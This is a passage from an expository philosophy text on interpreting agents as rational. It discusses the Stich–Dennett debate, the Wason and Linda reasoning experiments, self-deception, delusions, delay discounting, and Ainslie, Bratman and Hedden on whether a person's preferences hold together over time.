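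According to Stich, Dennett wavers between two responses. The "hard line" keeps the ideal of perfect rationality and plays down the difference between ideal agents and people. On this view, the interpreter has to abandon the intentional stance when someone falls too far short of the ideal. The "soft line" allows a family of imperfect intentional systems, each with specified weaknesses of memory or reasoning, and leaves researchers to find out which one best predicts a given person or species. Dennett came close to the soft line when he granted that people learn many generalisations about one another's beliefs from experience, but he insisted that they add these to an underlying framework of what it is rational to believe.

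Stich prefers the soft line, and he thinks two of his characters show why the hard line fails. Oscar is an engineer whose job is to stop factory operations that might cause an explosion. Three years after an explosion at the factory, an expert testifies at an inquiry that Oscar's data logically implied an equation that every safety engineer recognises as a sign of trouble. Oscar replies that nobody could have known this at the time, because a mathematician proved the necessary theorem only six months after the accident. This is an excellent excuse, and it depends on Oscar not having believed something that followed from his beliefs.

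Otto has a simpler job at the factory. He has to memorise instructions, including one to order an evacuation if the red light flashes. The light flashes and he does nothing. He can't excuse himself by saying that he knew the instructions and saw the light, but that it never occurred to him to order an evacuation. Anyone would suspect that he had been asleep, had never learned the instructions or had some sinister motive. Here people do what Dennett describes and look for a hidden belief or desire. Stich thinks this is because we can't imagine failing in that way ourselves, whereas anyone can imagine failing to anticipate a theorem.

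### Natural selection and true beliefs

Dennett could defend the hard line by arguing that evolution has made people nearly rational. Stich finds two faults in this argument.

The first is that natural selection favours beliefs that help an animal survive and reproduce, and these need not be true. An animal that lives among many kinds of wholesome food might fall ill after eating one of them. If it then believes that everything similar is poisonous, most of its new beliefs will be false. But avoiding good food does it little harm when there is plenty of other food, and eating something bad could kill it. Selection may therefore favour a way of forming beliefs that is usually wrong, provided it is right when a mistake would be dangerous.

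The second fault is inferring rational methods from true beliefs. Even if selection favoured true beliefs, it could produce them by methods a logician would reject. A rough rule can give the right answer nearly every time in the environment where it evolved, but people may apply it where it doesn't work.

Dennett could guarantee that selection favours rational methods by defining a rational method as whichever one selection favours. Stich replies that an interpreter could then no longer use logic and decision theory to work out what a creature ought to believe. The interpreter would have to study the creature's body, surroundings and history, which the intentional stance was supposed to make unnecessary.

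In 1971 Dennett argued that a system producing mostly false beliefs would not deserve to be called a belief system. This protects the link between belief and truth by making it part of the meaning of "belief". *Atribución de intencionalidad y racionalidad* (2016) objects that, even if we grant this, it doesn't explain how natural selection made any creature rational.

Dennett returned to the question nearly forty years later in *The evolution of misbelief*, written with the psychologist Ryan McKay. They look for false beliefs that evolution favoured for their own sake, and set aside cases in which an animal acts cautiously without being committed to a belief. This offers an answer to Stich's example, since an animal can avoid a doubtful berry because the risk isn't worth taking, without believing that the berry is poisonous. Of the candidates they examine, they accept only positive illusions,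 such as people's inflated views of their own abilities and prospects.

Wilson and Lynn (2010) think that useful belief systems depend heavily on false beliefs, though they find the case for positive illusions weak. Millikan (2010) doubts that even positive illusions are adaptive false beliefs. In their reply, *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief*, McKay and Dennett (2009) try to take a position between critics who see no convincing evidence for such beliefs and critics who see it everywhere. Dennett now accepts at least one exception, so evolution gives an interpreter a reason to expect mostly true beliefs but doesn't guarantee them.

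### Measuring others against ourselves

Stich wants to remove ideal rationality from the account altogether. On his theory, someone who says that a man believes it is raining means that he is in a state similar to the one that would lead her to say "it is raining" sincerely. Similarity depends partly on which inferences the states enter into. If the man accepted those words but drew none of the conclusions she would draw, she would hesitate to say that he believed it was raining.

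The comparison can be loose. In an example Stich takes from Dennett, Jacques shoots a Frenchman in Trafalgar Square, Sherlock arrests Jacques on the spot, and Tom reads about it in *The Times* and Boris in *Pravda*. All four believe that a Frenchman has committed a murder there. Dennett thinks their states of mind are too different for the shared belief to be one kind of inner state. Stich answers that the states need only be similar enough for the purposes of the conversation.

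His theory explains why we can easily say what people believe when their errors are familiar, but not when they are strange. We also make slips in arithmetic and forget things, so the boy and the astronaut are enough like us to have ordinary beliefs. Otto is not, if his story is true, and neither are people with severe mental illness, whose inferences may differ so much from ours that we no longer know what to say they believe. The theory is closely related to the principle of humanity, which also starts from what the interpreter would think.

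Stich's more basic reason for giving up the ideal is that he doubts "what a system ought to believe" has a clear meaning. Ought Descartes to have believed his theory that vortices carry the planets around? Ought a frog to believe that there is an insect to its right, or only that there is food there, or that something tasty will arrive if it flicks out its tongue? We sometimes answer by appealing to logic and sometimes by considering what would help the animal survive, and Stich sees no prospect of a general theory that would settle all these questions.

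### Dennett's reply

Dennett (1981) adds details to the lemonade stand example in *Making Sense of Ourselves*. The lemonade costs twelve cents. The customer hands over a quarter, and the boy gives him a dime and a penny, which is two cents short. When the customer points this out, the boy will probably look surprised, blush, apologise and hand over two more cents. We expect surprise because he believes he gave the right change, and a blush because he doesn't want to cheat anyone, or to seem to. We expect him to see the error at once because he knows that twenty-five minus twelve is thirteen.

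Almost everything we can predict about the boy, except the mistake itself, still depends on treating him as rational. If he knows the right answer and wants to give it, no belief or desire explains why he handed over eleven cents. Dennett argues that we could keep adding beliefs to make sense of the mistake, but each would lead us to expect other behaviour that we don't find. At some point we have to say that something went wrong in the process, which is a claim about how he is designed.

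Dennett uses "rational" as a general term of approval for ways of thinking, and allows us to revise our view of which ways deserve it. He doesn't use it to mean believing everything that follows from one's beliefs, or being perfectly consistent.

Dennett's reply works well for the boy. People do immediately think of a slip, as Stich says, and they understand it against a background of sensible beliefs, as Dennett says. The explanation of a slip belongs to the design stance, but this matters less than Dennett suggests. The fact that the boy isn't good at sums is information about his design, but it is very easy to get, and anyone can combine it with the intentional stance to predict that he will make more mistakes with larger bills.

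The astronaut who forgot the asteroid is a harder case. He evidently believed it was there, since he would have mentioned it if anyone had asked, but the belief didn't affect his calculation. To explain this, an interpreter has to distinguish between having a belief and having it in mind, and she can't predict from the idea of rationality alone when someone will fail to bring a belief to mind.

Stich is right about Oscar if rationality means believing every logical consequence of one's beliefs, and Dennett now agrees that it doesn't. But the more freely Dennett adjusts what counts as rational, the less definite the assumption of rationality becomes, and the more pressing Stich's questions about Descartes and the frog become. Stich and Dennett hardly differ about Otto.

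Stich's own theory, like the principle of humanity, does worst with systems that reason better than the interpreter. An interpreter can easily suppose that a strong chess program has noticed a threat she overlooked. When a system reasons differently from her, it troubles her much less if its reasoning is better than hers, and only an idea of good reasoning that goes beyond her own performance can explain this.

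### Two experiments on reasoning

Stich objects that the hard line makes a whole branch of psychology incoherent, since psychologists who study errors in reasoning describe people as having beliefs and reasoning badly from them. In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, he remarks that much of what these psychologists have found would appall Aristotle, who thought man was a rational animal.

The English psychologist Peter Wason devised one of the best-known tests of reasoning in the 1960s. The participant sees four cards marked E, K, 4 and 7, and learns that every card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The experimenter then states the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The participant must say which cards they would need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

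The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. Turning over the 4 is useless, since the rule doesn't say that consonants can't have even numbers. In 1970 Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird published the combined results of four experiments of this kind, with 128 participants. In terms of these four cards, the choices were:

| Cards chosen | Participants | Share |
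|---|---|---|
| E and 4 | 59 | 46% |
| E only | 42 | 33% |
| E, 4 and 7 | 9 | 7% |
| E and 7 (correct) | 5 | 4% |
| Other choices | 13 | 10% |

An interpreter who expected everyone to choose correctly would have been right 4 per cent of the time. She would have done slightly better by guessing at random among the sixteen possible selections, which include choosing no cards. But she would have been right about both letter cards for at least 115 of the 128 people, who turned over the E and left the K alone. Any mistakes these people made were on the number cards.

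The result has held up. In 2018 Marco Ragni, Ilir Kola and Johnson-Laird reviewed 228 experiments with the task, and only about a fifth of participants chose correctly in versions with abstract material like Wason's. People do much better with some other material. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked forty students in Florida to imagine being police officers checking for violations of the rule that beer drinkers must be over nineteen. The cards showed a beer, a Coke and the ages 22 and 16. Of the forty, 29 correctly chose the beer and the 16-year-old, although none solved an abstract version. These students resemble Dennett's creature that follows a rule on some subjects and not on others, and we can still ascribe beliefs to them.

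Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the other famous test in 1983. They described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

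A misunderstanding probably explains some of the students' original answers, but not most. They may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, in which case their answer was sensible. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by changing the first option to say that Linda is a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement, and 57 per cent of a new group still made the error.

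Later experiments have found the same error at varying rates. Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin repeated the Linda problem in 2010, and 58 per cent of people working alone got it wrong. The rate fell to 33 per cent when they offered a small payment for the correct answer, and to about 10 per cent when people were offered payment and could discuss the question in groups of three. In 2020 Ethan Ludwin-Peery and colleagues found the same kind of error without using a story about a person. Their participants watched videos of physical scenes and judged two events together to be more likely than one of them alone.

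These experiments refute the claim that people always draw the simple conclusions relevant to their task, but they don't show that an interpreter can do without assumptions about rationality. To count choosing E and 4 as a mistake, Wason had to assume that participants understood the rule, believed his description of the cards and wanted to answer correctly. If they had been picking cards they liked, their choice would not have been a mistake in reasoning.

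Some psychologists defend the participants by reinterpreting what they were trying to do. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that people treat Wason's task as a way to find out what is generally true, and that turning over the 4 is then often informative, provided vowels and even numbers are rare. This is the first move Dennett described, in which the interpreter revises her view of someone's goals or information before she doubts his rationality. The explanation does more than excuse whatever people chose, because it predicts that their choices will change when vowels and even numbers become common. Tests of that prediction have given mixed results.

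The errors also follow a pattern. Someone who knows the earlier results can predict that a given person will choose either E and 4 or E alone, and will be right about 79 per cent of the time. Knowing only that people are irrational would not be enough to make this prediction, because there are many ways to get the answer wrong. As with the dots in Dennett's frames, unpredictable errors do the most damage.

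### Minimal rationality

Someone can make such errors and still be a believer by Cherniak's standard, which requires only some of the useful inferences and does not require any particular one. The standard also requires a believer to remove some of the contradictions he notices, but not all of them.

Cherniak calculates how far out of reach perfect consistency is. One way to check whether a set of beliefs is consistent is to write a truth table, with a line for every combination of true and false. Two independent statements need four lines, three need eight, and 138 need 2<sup>138</sup>, or about 3.5 × 10<sup>41</sup>. A computer that checked each line in the time light takes to cross a proton would still not have finished if it had started at the beginning of the universe. Everyone has far more than 138 beliefs, so nobody can make their beliefs consistent by this method, and an ideal of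 rationality that demands it is a poor guide to what people will do.

Limits on memory cause more familiar mistakes. Cherniak describes a man who wants to know whether a petrol tank is empty and lights a match to look inside. He knows that flames ignite petrol and that a match has a flame, and he doesn't want to die, but he doesn't bring these beliefs together in time. The astronaut who forgot the asteroid made the same kind of mistake. Cherniak argues that people can think about only a small part of what they believe at once, so contradictions can survive for years when the conflicting beliefs never come to mind together.

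This makes some lapses predictable, like the one by the trumpet player who has not thought about his landlord for months. An interpreter can expect them and still ask what someone has reason to do.

Cherniak doesn't say how many inferences a believer must make. This is reasonable for his purpose, since many concepts have clear cases and no sharp boundary. But as a result, minimal rationality by itself predicts very little. If all we know about someone below the dam is that he makes some useful inferences, we can't tell whether he will make the one that would save his life. We also need to know which inferences are easy for people and what he is thinking about.

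### Self-deception and the divided mind

A man with a match may never have noticed that his beliefs conflict, but self-deception is more puzzling because the person seems to arrange the conflict himself. In "Deception and Division" (1985), Davidson gives the example of Carlos, who is about to take his driving test after failing it twice. His instructor has been discouraging, but Carlos knows the examiner personally and has faith in his own charm. He knows that the evidence as a whole suggests he will fail. Because the thought of failing again is painful, he dwells on the encouraging facts, avoids thinking about the others and comes to believe that he will pass.

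Carlos has a reason for wanting to believe that he will pass, but that reason isn't evidence that he will. Davidson thinks all irrationality of this sort involves a mental state that causes another without being a reason for it. This is normal between two people. In an example from his earlier "Paradoxes of Irrationality", a man grows a beautiful flower because he would like his neighbour to come into his garden. The neighbour sees it, wants a closer look and comes in. The man's desire caused the neighbour's, but it wasn't the neighbour's reason for wanting a closer look or for coming in.

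Davidson concludes that a single mind can contain parts that affect one another in this way. Each part is a largely rational pattern of beliefs and desires, and the irrationality lies in how one part acts on another. Carlos normally accepts that he should believe what the evidence as a whole supports. If he applied that principle here, he would have to give up his hopeful belief, so Davidson places the principle and the belief in different parts of Carlos's mind. These parts aren't little people, and they share most of their contents, including Carlos's belief about where the test centre is.

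This allows Davidson to keep a strict view of contradiction. He thinks someone can believe that he will pass and also believe that he won't, but can't combine them into the belief that he both will and won't. The boundary keeps the two beliefs apart. It divides a person at a single time, whereas other proposals treat someone's earlier and later selves as different agents.

Such a division is useful to an interpreter if she can tell beforehand which part will guide which acts. Suppose Carlos tells his friends that he is sure to pass but quietly renews his bus ticket for another year. She might learn to predict what he says from his hopes and how he spends money from his fears. If she can identify which part guided him only after he has acted, the division does not help her predict what he will do. She could then explain any behaviour by adding another part, much as someone could explain anything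 a lectern did by changing the desires they attribute to it.

The philosopher Alfred Mele thinks most self-deception requires neither contradictory beliefs nor a divided mind. A wish can affect which facts someone notices and how much evidence he demands, leaving him with a false belief. On this view, Carlos believes only that he will pass. The bus ticket would count against this account, though not decisively, since a man who thinks he will probably pass might still buy a ticket in case he doesn't. Mele's explanation requires fewer beliefs, so an interpreter has good reason to try it first.

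### Delusions

Delusions are a harder test of the connection between belief and rationality. Someone with Capgras delusion says that an impostor has replaced a person close to him, often his wife. He may admit that the woman looks exactly like his wife and knows everything she knows, but no argument changes his mind. Yet he may not search for his real wife or call the police, and may go on living amicably with the supposed impostor.

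Some philosophers and psychiatrists conclude that a man with the delusion that his wife is an impostor doesn't really believe it. The psychiatrist German Berrios called delusions empty speech acts, which only look like statements of belief. The philosopher Gregory Currie suggested that the patient imagines something and mistakes this for believing it. Dennett's early work offers a similar option by distinguishing beliefs, which guide what a creature does, from opinions, which are commitments to the truth of particular sentences. An interpreter could then say that the man has the opinion that his wife is an impostor, but that more sensible beliefs guide most of what he does.

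Lisa Bortolotti argues in *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2009) that delusions are beliefs. She considers three ways in which they seem to fall short:

- They fit badly with the person's other beliefs.
- They lack good evidence and survive strong evidence against them.
- The person may fail to act on them or to give good reasons for them.

Bortolotti replies in each case that ordinary beliefs have the same faults. Superstitious people often hold beliefs that clash with the rest of what they know. People keep their prejudices despite excellent evidence against them. Others sincerely say that exercise matters but never exercise. Nobody denies that these people have beliefs, so the same faults can't show that a deluded person has none. Delusions are usually more irrational than ordinary beliefs, but she finds no kind of irrationality unique to them.

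This is a strong argument against any rule that a belief must meet a fixed standard of rationality. It works less well against Dennett's view that ascriptions become less definite as behaviour departs from the pattern. He can accept that superstitions and delusions lie on the same scale, and add that at the far end there may be no fact about exactly what the person believes. Bortolotti herself requires that we can make some sense of what a believer does. She treats assumptions about a believer's rationality as guides that an interpreter can revise, which is close to Stich's soft line without the ideal of rationality.

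In later work, McKay and Dennett class delusions as misbeliefs caused by a breakdown in the system that forms beliefs. This fits Bortolotti's view that delusions are beliefs, and Dennett's 1971 view that an interpreter has to leave the intentional stance to explain how they arose. The interpreter can still use the stance to predict what happens next. If a man thinks that an impostor is cooking his dinner, he may well refuse to eat it, which makes sense given his belief. It is harder to predict whether he will act on the delusion at all. Some people with Capgras delusion have attacked the supposed impostor, while others do nothing, and an interpreter who knows only what they say cannot tell the two groups apart.

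## Systems that are inconsistent over time

Most of the contradictions so far were between attitudes that someone holds at the same time, but people's attitudes also change from one day to the next. This matters because an interpreter usually learns what someone believes and wants on one occasion and predicts what he will do on another. The listener in Mrs Gardner's kitchen could be right only if the caller kept wanting wine until the car reached the shop, and then still wanted to go home. If the caller's desires had changed at every junction, the call would have been useless as evidence, even if the caller had acted sensibly on each new desire.

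An interpreter can also work out what someone wants only if that person's attitudes last. The observer in the park saw the man under the tree step away from a drip and later leave when the rain stopped, and she concluded that he wanted to stay dry. These acts were some minutes apart, so they are evidence of a single desire only if he had it the whole time. If he might have wanted to stay dry at first and to get wet five minutes later, she would have to explain each act separately, and too many explanations fit a single act.

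The intentional stance can work on a system whose attitudes change over time, but only if the interpreter can discover some connection between its current attitudes and its earlier ones.

### Four kinds of change

Suppose a man has ordered tea in the same café every morning for a month, and today he orders coffee. He may have learned something, for instance that the café has switched to a cheaper brand of tea. He still wants a good hot drink, and anyone who knew his tastes and the new brand could have predicted the change. A change caused by forgetting can be predicted in a similar way, by an interpreter who knows what he has forgotten.

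Suppose a man who usually buys tea buys coffee today, perhaps because he has gone off tea. No new information explains the change, so this is a mild case of inconsistency over time. An interpreter who expected him to buy tea is wrong today, but she can expect coffee from tomorrow. Most of what she knew about him, such as when he arrives and how much he will pay, is still true.

Someone might resolve every evening to drink tea the next day, then order coffee every morning. This is a preference reversal, in which someone's preference between two options changes although the options don't. His evening and morning preferences conflict, but an observer who has watched him for a few weeks can predict both.

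A customer's choices may also follow no pattern. He orders tea on some days and coffee on others, and nothing anyone could find out about him or the café helps to predict which.

On the first morning he orders coffee, an interpreter can't tell which of these has happened. She can ask whether he has heard anything about the tea, but otherwise she has to wait and see what he orders next.

### Fifty units soon or a hundred later

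Psychologists have a simple model of how a regular reversal can come about. People and other animals value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, which psychologists call delay discounting. Suppose that for a certain person the present value of a reward is

amount / (1 + 0.25 × days of delay).

He can have fifty units on day 10 or a hundred on day 20. The formula gives these values as the days pass:

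| Day | Value of 50 on day 10 | Value of 100 on day 20 | He prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.3 | 16.7 | 100 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 18.2 | 100 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 20.0 | neither |
| 6 | 25.0 | 22.2 | 50 |
| 8 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 50 |
| 10 | 50.0 | 28.6 | 50 |

His preference flips on day 4, six days before the smaller reward. We can find this point by supposing that the smaller reward is *x* days away and setting the two values equal:

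50 / (1 + 0.25*x*) = 100 / (1 + 0.25(*x* + 10)).

The solution is *x* = 6. The rewards have not changed and he has learned nothing new. The flip occurs because the formula makes the value of a reward rise very steeply just before it arrives, and the smaller reward arrives first.

This curve is called hyperbolic. Economists have traditionally used an exponential curve, on which a reward loses the same proportion of its value for each day of delay. If the loss is 5 per cent a day, waiting ten more days always cuts a reward's value by about 40 per cent. The hundred units are worth about 1.2 times as much as the fifty on every day up to day 10, so the preference never reverses.

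The person with the hyperbolic curve is inconsistent, but an interpreter who knows his formula can predict that he will promise on day 0 to wait for the hundred but will take the fifty on day 10. If he knows this about himself, she can also predict that he will try to prevent the switch. On day 0 he would give up as much as 2.4 units, the difference between the two values, to make his choice binding. The psychiatrist George Ainslie found something like this in pigeons in 1974. Most of his pigeons pecked a key to get a small amount of food immediately instead of waiting for more. But when an earlier peck on another key would remove the immediate option, three of the ten consistently made that peck.

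It is harder to predict when a real person's preference will flip. Glautier and colleagues (*In Search of the Preference Reversal Zone*, 2022) used 160 questions about imaginary payments to measure how steeply each of 107 people discounted £820 and £1,000. They then used each person's discount curve to choose pairs of questions on which that person should reverse. Very few did. Most took the smaller sum both times, although they had mostly chosen the larger sum in pairs where the model predicted it for both questions. Their preferences presumably flipped somewhere in between, at shorter delays than the model predicted. The delays in the second set of questions averaged more than four years, against about four months in the first, so the curves may have failed because the experimenters extended them too far.

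Glautier and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher, who added sixty days to both delays. Even on questions where the hyperbolic curve predicted a reversal, most people made the same choice, and those who changed were as likely to change in one direction as in the other. There is good evidence that preference reversals happen in both pigeons and people, but a curve fitted to someone's earlier choices is a poor guide to when they will happen. An interpreter might predict them better by noticing when the person gave in last time.

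### Sixty-four choices

A longer record helps distinguish the kinds of change. Suppose four people each choose between A and B every day for 64 days. One always chooses A. Another chooses A until some date and B from then on. A third chooses A on weekdays and B at weekends, and the fourth tosses a fair coin each day. As with the frames of dots, we can compare the records by how much information it takes to describe them. The figures don't include the few words needed to say what sort of rule each person follows.

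| Record | What the description has to specify | Bits | Best guess for day 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | which option | 1 | A |
| One switch | the date of the switch | about 6 | B |
| Weekday rule | a choice for each day of the week | 7 | depends on the day |
| Fair coin | every choice | 64 | none |

The date takes about six bits because there are roughly 64 dates to choose from, and 64 is 2<sup>6</sup>. If the records covered 640 days, the date would take a little over nine bits and the weekday rule would still take seven, but the coin tosses would take 640 bits.

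Someone who changes permanently or follows a weekly rule is therefore almost as easy to describe as someone who never changes. An interpreter who watches day by day will be wrong on the day of a permanent change, and perhaps doubtful for a few days afterwards. A weekly rule will confuse her for a week or two, and then she will make no more mistakes.

Several changes of mind also leave a usable pattern. If someone switches ten times in 64 days on unpredictable dates, specifying the dates takes about 37 bits. An interpreter who always expects him to repeat the previous day's choice will be right 53 times out of 63. But if he switches about 32 times on unpredictable dates, she can't use yesterday's choice to predict today's, and his record is like the coin's. Frequent switching is a problem only when the dates are unpredictable, since someone who switched every day would be perfectly predictable.

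### Could the coin-tosser just be indifferent?

We might say that the person with the coin is not inconsistent. If he doesn't care whether he gets A or B, he has no reason to choose the same one every day, and tossing a coin is a sensible way to decide. Donald Davidson did experiments on choice before he wrote about interpretation, and in 1959 he and the economist Jacob Marschak remarked that one can interpret every inconsistent choice as indifference. Even someone who chooses *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a* might be indifferent between all three.

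Indifference is a good explanation when its other predictions turn out to be true. Someone who is indifferent between A and B should take A every time if we add a small bonus to it, and should refuse to pay to exchange one for the other. If they pay to swap A for B on Monday and pay to swap back on Tuesday, they evidently do care, and their preferences have changed.

The bonus test has an exception. Michael Bratman's *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017) discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and going to fight with the Free French. He cares deeply about both but can't weigh one against the other. If he were indifferent, making one option slightly better would decide the matter, but it needn't when he is torn like this. If the Free French offered him a warmer coat, he would probably be as torn as before. He might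 waver for weeks, and a record of his changing choices would look much like the record of coin tosses.

The coin-tosser's other behavior also matters. If he goes to work, feeds his cat and keeps away from the edge of the railway platform, an interpreter can treat him as a rational agent who has no preference between A and B. If he chose just as randomly between food and poison, or between his own coat and a stranger's, we could still call him consistent by saying that he is indifferent to everything. But this would help the interpreter no more than the story about the lectern's wishes.

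### Asking the same question twice

People are somewhere between the steady chooser and the coin. Economists and psychologists have often offered people a choice between two gambles, then offered the same choice again later in the experiment. In 1989 Colin Camerer found that people reversed 31.6 per cent of these choices, and Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found 26.5 per cent. In 1994 John Hey and Chris Orme asked eighty people the same hundred questions on two occasions and reported a reversal rate of about 25 per cent.

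Someone choosing by coin toss would reverse half the time, but a person who reverses a quarter of the time can still be fairly predictable. Suppose he prefers one gamble in each pair and chooses it with the same probability *p* every time, whatever the pair. He will then reverse with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is a quarter when *p* is about 0.85. An interpreter who knew his preferences would predict about 85 per cent of his choices correctly, and a record of 64 such choices would take about 38 bits. He would also reverse a quarter of the time if he had no preference in half the pairs and always chose consistently in the others, but then the interpreter could predict only 75 per cent of his choices.

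People choose more consistently between some pairs of options than others. In a study published in 1951, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee repeatedly offered students and members of the National Guard the same small bets. As the prize grew, each person accepted a bet more often, rather than switching at one exact prize from always refusing to always accepting. Choices were least consistent where the person cared least which way he chose, so indifference is probably part of the explanation. But Hey and Orme's participants could also say that they didn't care, so indifference is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

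### Dividing a person into several agents

An interpreter can attribute a person's conflicting preferences to different agents in the same body. Davidson explained Carlos's self-deception by dividing his mind in a similar way. Ainslie applies the idea to people whose preferences change over time. In *Picoeconomics* (1992) and *Breakdown of Will* (2001), he describes a person as a collection of competing interests. The man choosing between fifty units and a hundred has a long-range interest in waiting and a short-range interest in taking the fifty, and the short-range interest becomes dominant as day 10 approaches.

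Ainslie thinks these interests bargain with each other, and that willpower comes from people grouping their choices. Suppose the man will face the same choice ten times, once every ten days, and believes that if he takes the fifty now he will take it every time. By his own formula, when the first fifty is available, ten payments of fifty are worth a total of 97.1 units. Ten payments of a hundred, each coming ten days after the fifty it replaces, are worth 98.0. He will therefore wait, although he would take the fifty if he considered this choice alone. With only nine choices, he would still take the fifty.

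Bratman objects to the idea of a bargain between someone's earlier and later selves. The earlier self is gone when the later one acts, so it can't respond if the later one breaks the agreement. This is a good objection to treating the agreement as a contract, but it is weaker against Ainslie's account, in which the man keeps to his rule because he cares about the remaining payments and expects to lose them if he gives in now.

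The man's formula already predicts whether he will choose fifty or a hundred on each day, so dividing him into two competing interests adds nothing. The division is more useful once he starts making rules for himself. If he has resolved not to drink, Ainslie's account leads us to expect him to look for an exception that won't set a precedent, and so to be more likely to give in on his birthday than on an ordinary Tuesday.

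Humphrey and Dennett (1989), in *Speaking for Our Selves*, consider a much more dramatic division. Humphrey, a psychologist, and Dennett met patients with what psychiatrists then called multiple personality disorder and now call dissociative identity disorder. A typical patient had a "host" personality and several others, often with their own names, ways of talking and memories. The host usually remembered nothing of what happened when another personality was in charge. One patient kept finding her tidy living room in a mess and suspected that other people were playing tricks on her.

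Humphrey and Dennett suggest that what a patient with multiple personality disorder says may make better sense if we attribute it to several selves, much as a Bible scholar may decide that a book has more than one author. They argue that nobody has a supervisor in the brain who is the real self, and they compare a self to a head of state, who speaks for the country without running everything in it. On their account, most people settle on one spokesman, but some may alternate between several. They conclude that we can have the same grounds for assigning several selves to a patient as for assigning one self to anyone else.

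On this view, we can't decide how many agents there are just by counting bodies. Rovane (2014) similarly claims that rational unity always takes effort and will, and that part of a human life can achieve it as well as a whole life.

An interpreter still has to show that several agents predict the patient better than one muddled agent does. Humphrey and Dennett found surprisingly little evidence of this from outside the clinic. Many patients had families and jobs, and often nobody around them had noticed anything very peculiar before the diagnosis. Therapists may also have encouraged some patients to divide themselves. Humphrey and Dennett think the resulting selves would still be real, but an interpreter who met the patient at work would want to know whether those selves appeared there too.

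Separate memories would be the best reason to treat one patient as several agents, because each agent would then act on different information. Humphrey and Dennett mention tests in which one personality couldn't recall what another had just learned. Later results give less support for separate memories. In 2003 Rafaële Huntjens and colleagues tested patients who reported this kind of amnesia, and the patients' performance showed that knowledge had carried over from one personality to another.

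The interpreter also has to know beforehand which agent will act, as with the parts of Carlos's mind. Describing the coin-tosser as two perfectly consistent people, one who always wants A and one who always wants B, would only move the disorder from his preferences to the timetable of who is in charge. Specifying that timetable for the 64 days would take 64 bits.

### A new agent every day, or a new preference in every setting

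If two agents aren't enough, an interpreter could suppose that there is a different agent each day, each wanting whatever he chose that day. No agent ever changes his mind, so the inconsistency disappears. But she then has only one choice from each agent, so her account of the coin-tosser would fit all 64 of his choices and still give her no idea what the agent of day 65 will want. To predict that, she would have to assume that he resembles the earlier agents, which brings back the lasting attitudes she had tried to do without.

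She can avoid this by treating the man with the weekday rule as one agent whose preferences depend on the setting. He has always preferred A on weekdays and B at weekends. People often describe one another this way, saying that a colleague is generous with friends and mean at work, or that he only wants a cigarette when he is drinking.

Each new setting an observer adds makes her account of an agent longer, and she has to be able to recognise the setting before he acts. If she keeps dividing settings until no two days are alike, she will end up treating him as a new agent every day. She can check a rule about settings by testing it on days other than the ones she used to find it. If his behaviour really does differ at weekends, a rule about weekends will keep working on the new days, whereas an elaborate rule fitted to coin tosses will be right about half the time.

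Sometimes a person whose choices vary according to a rule was never inconsistent. Suppose someone goes to bed early on weekdays because he has to get up for work, but stays up late on Saturdays. A late night on Tuesday would leave him tired at work and a late night on Saturday would not, so the options differ, and he has one steady desire not to be tired at work. This is a better explanation than a bare rule about weekdays, because we can also use it to predict what he will do on a public holiday.

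### Bratman on plans

Bratman holds that planning ties a person's actions together over time. People can't think everything through again at every moment, so they make plans that settle some questions in advance. A plan is usually incomplete at first. Someone who has decided to get a law degree still has to work out how, and the decision rules out options that would conflict with it.

Bratman imagines that Sartre's young man decides to stay with his mother, then reconsiders and decides to fight. Each decision would express something he really cares about, so at each time he would be in charge of what he does. But by shuffling between them he would be less in charge of his life over time. Bratman compares being in charge of one's life over time with acting together with other people. People who act together intend to do something by way of one another's intentions, and they make their detailed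 plans fit. Similarly, someone who decides in the morning how to answer a question in an evening interview expects his later self to carry out the plan, and in the evening he sees himself as carrying out his earlier decision.

Temptation is harder to explain in this way. Suppose a woman resolves in the morning to have only one drink at a party. She knows that at the party she will think it better to have more, and that she will regret it afterwards if she does. She must then either act against what she thinks best at the time or abandon her plan. Bratman's solution is that she may also care about governing her own life over time, and this can make her prefer, on the whole, to keep the resolution. He allows that other things may matter more to her that night.

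*On self-governance over time* (2021) raises doubts about whether any idea of self-governance over time can give everyone a reason to keep to their plans, as Bratman wants. Even if none can, an interpreter can predict much more when people do keep to their plans. The young man's values don't settle whether he will stay or go, so she can't predict his choice from them, but once he has decided, she can predict what he will do from his plan. Plans also help when only the details change. If a law student switches from criminal law to the law of accidents, the interpreter can still expect him to be at the law school next year.

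### Hedden on rationality at a time

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Brian Hedden denies that any basic requirements of rationality apply across time. He argues that what a person ought to believe now depends only on their present state of mind, including what they now remember. On this view, a person is no more bound by their own beliefs at other times than by other people's beliefs.

Hedden begins with a case that seems to count against him. Fickle Frank is a physicist who changes his mind about quantum mechanics several times a day without learning anything new. He seems irrational, while physicists at a conference who disagree with one another in the same ways may be perfectly reasonable. This suggests that people have to agree with their own earlier opinions in a way that they don't have to agree with other people's. Hedden answers that the physicists presumably have different evidence,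 while Frank has the same evidence all day. He thinks any body of evidence supports exactly one set of degrees of belief. If so, Frank goes wrong because at most one of his opinions fits his evidence, and physicists who shared all their evidence would be just as wrong to disagree.

Hedden supports his view with a thought experiment. A machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body, and makes two exact copies of her, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original. Hedden argues that we can work out what each copy ought to believe from its evidence alone, without settling that question.

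On this account, people who are rational at each moment have fairly stable beliefs because their evidence is fairly stable. They remember most of what they knew yesterday, so they ought to believe most of what they believed yesterday.

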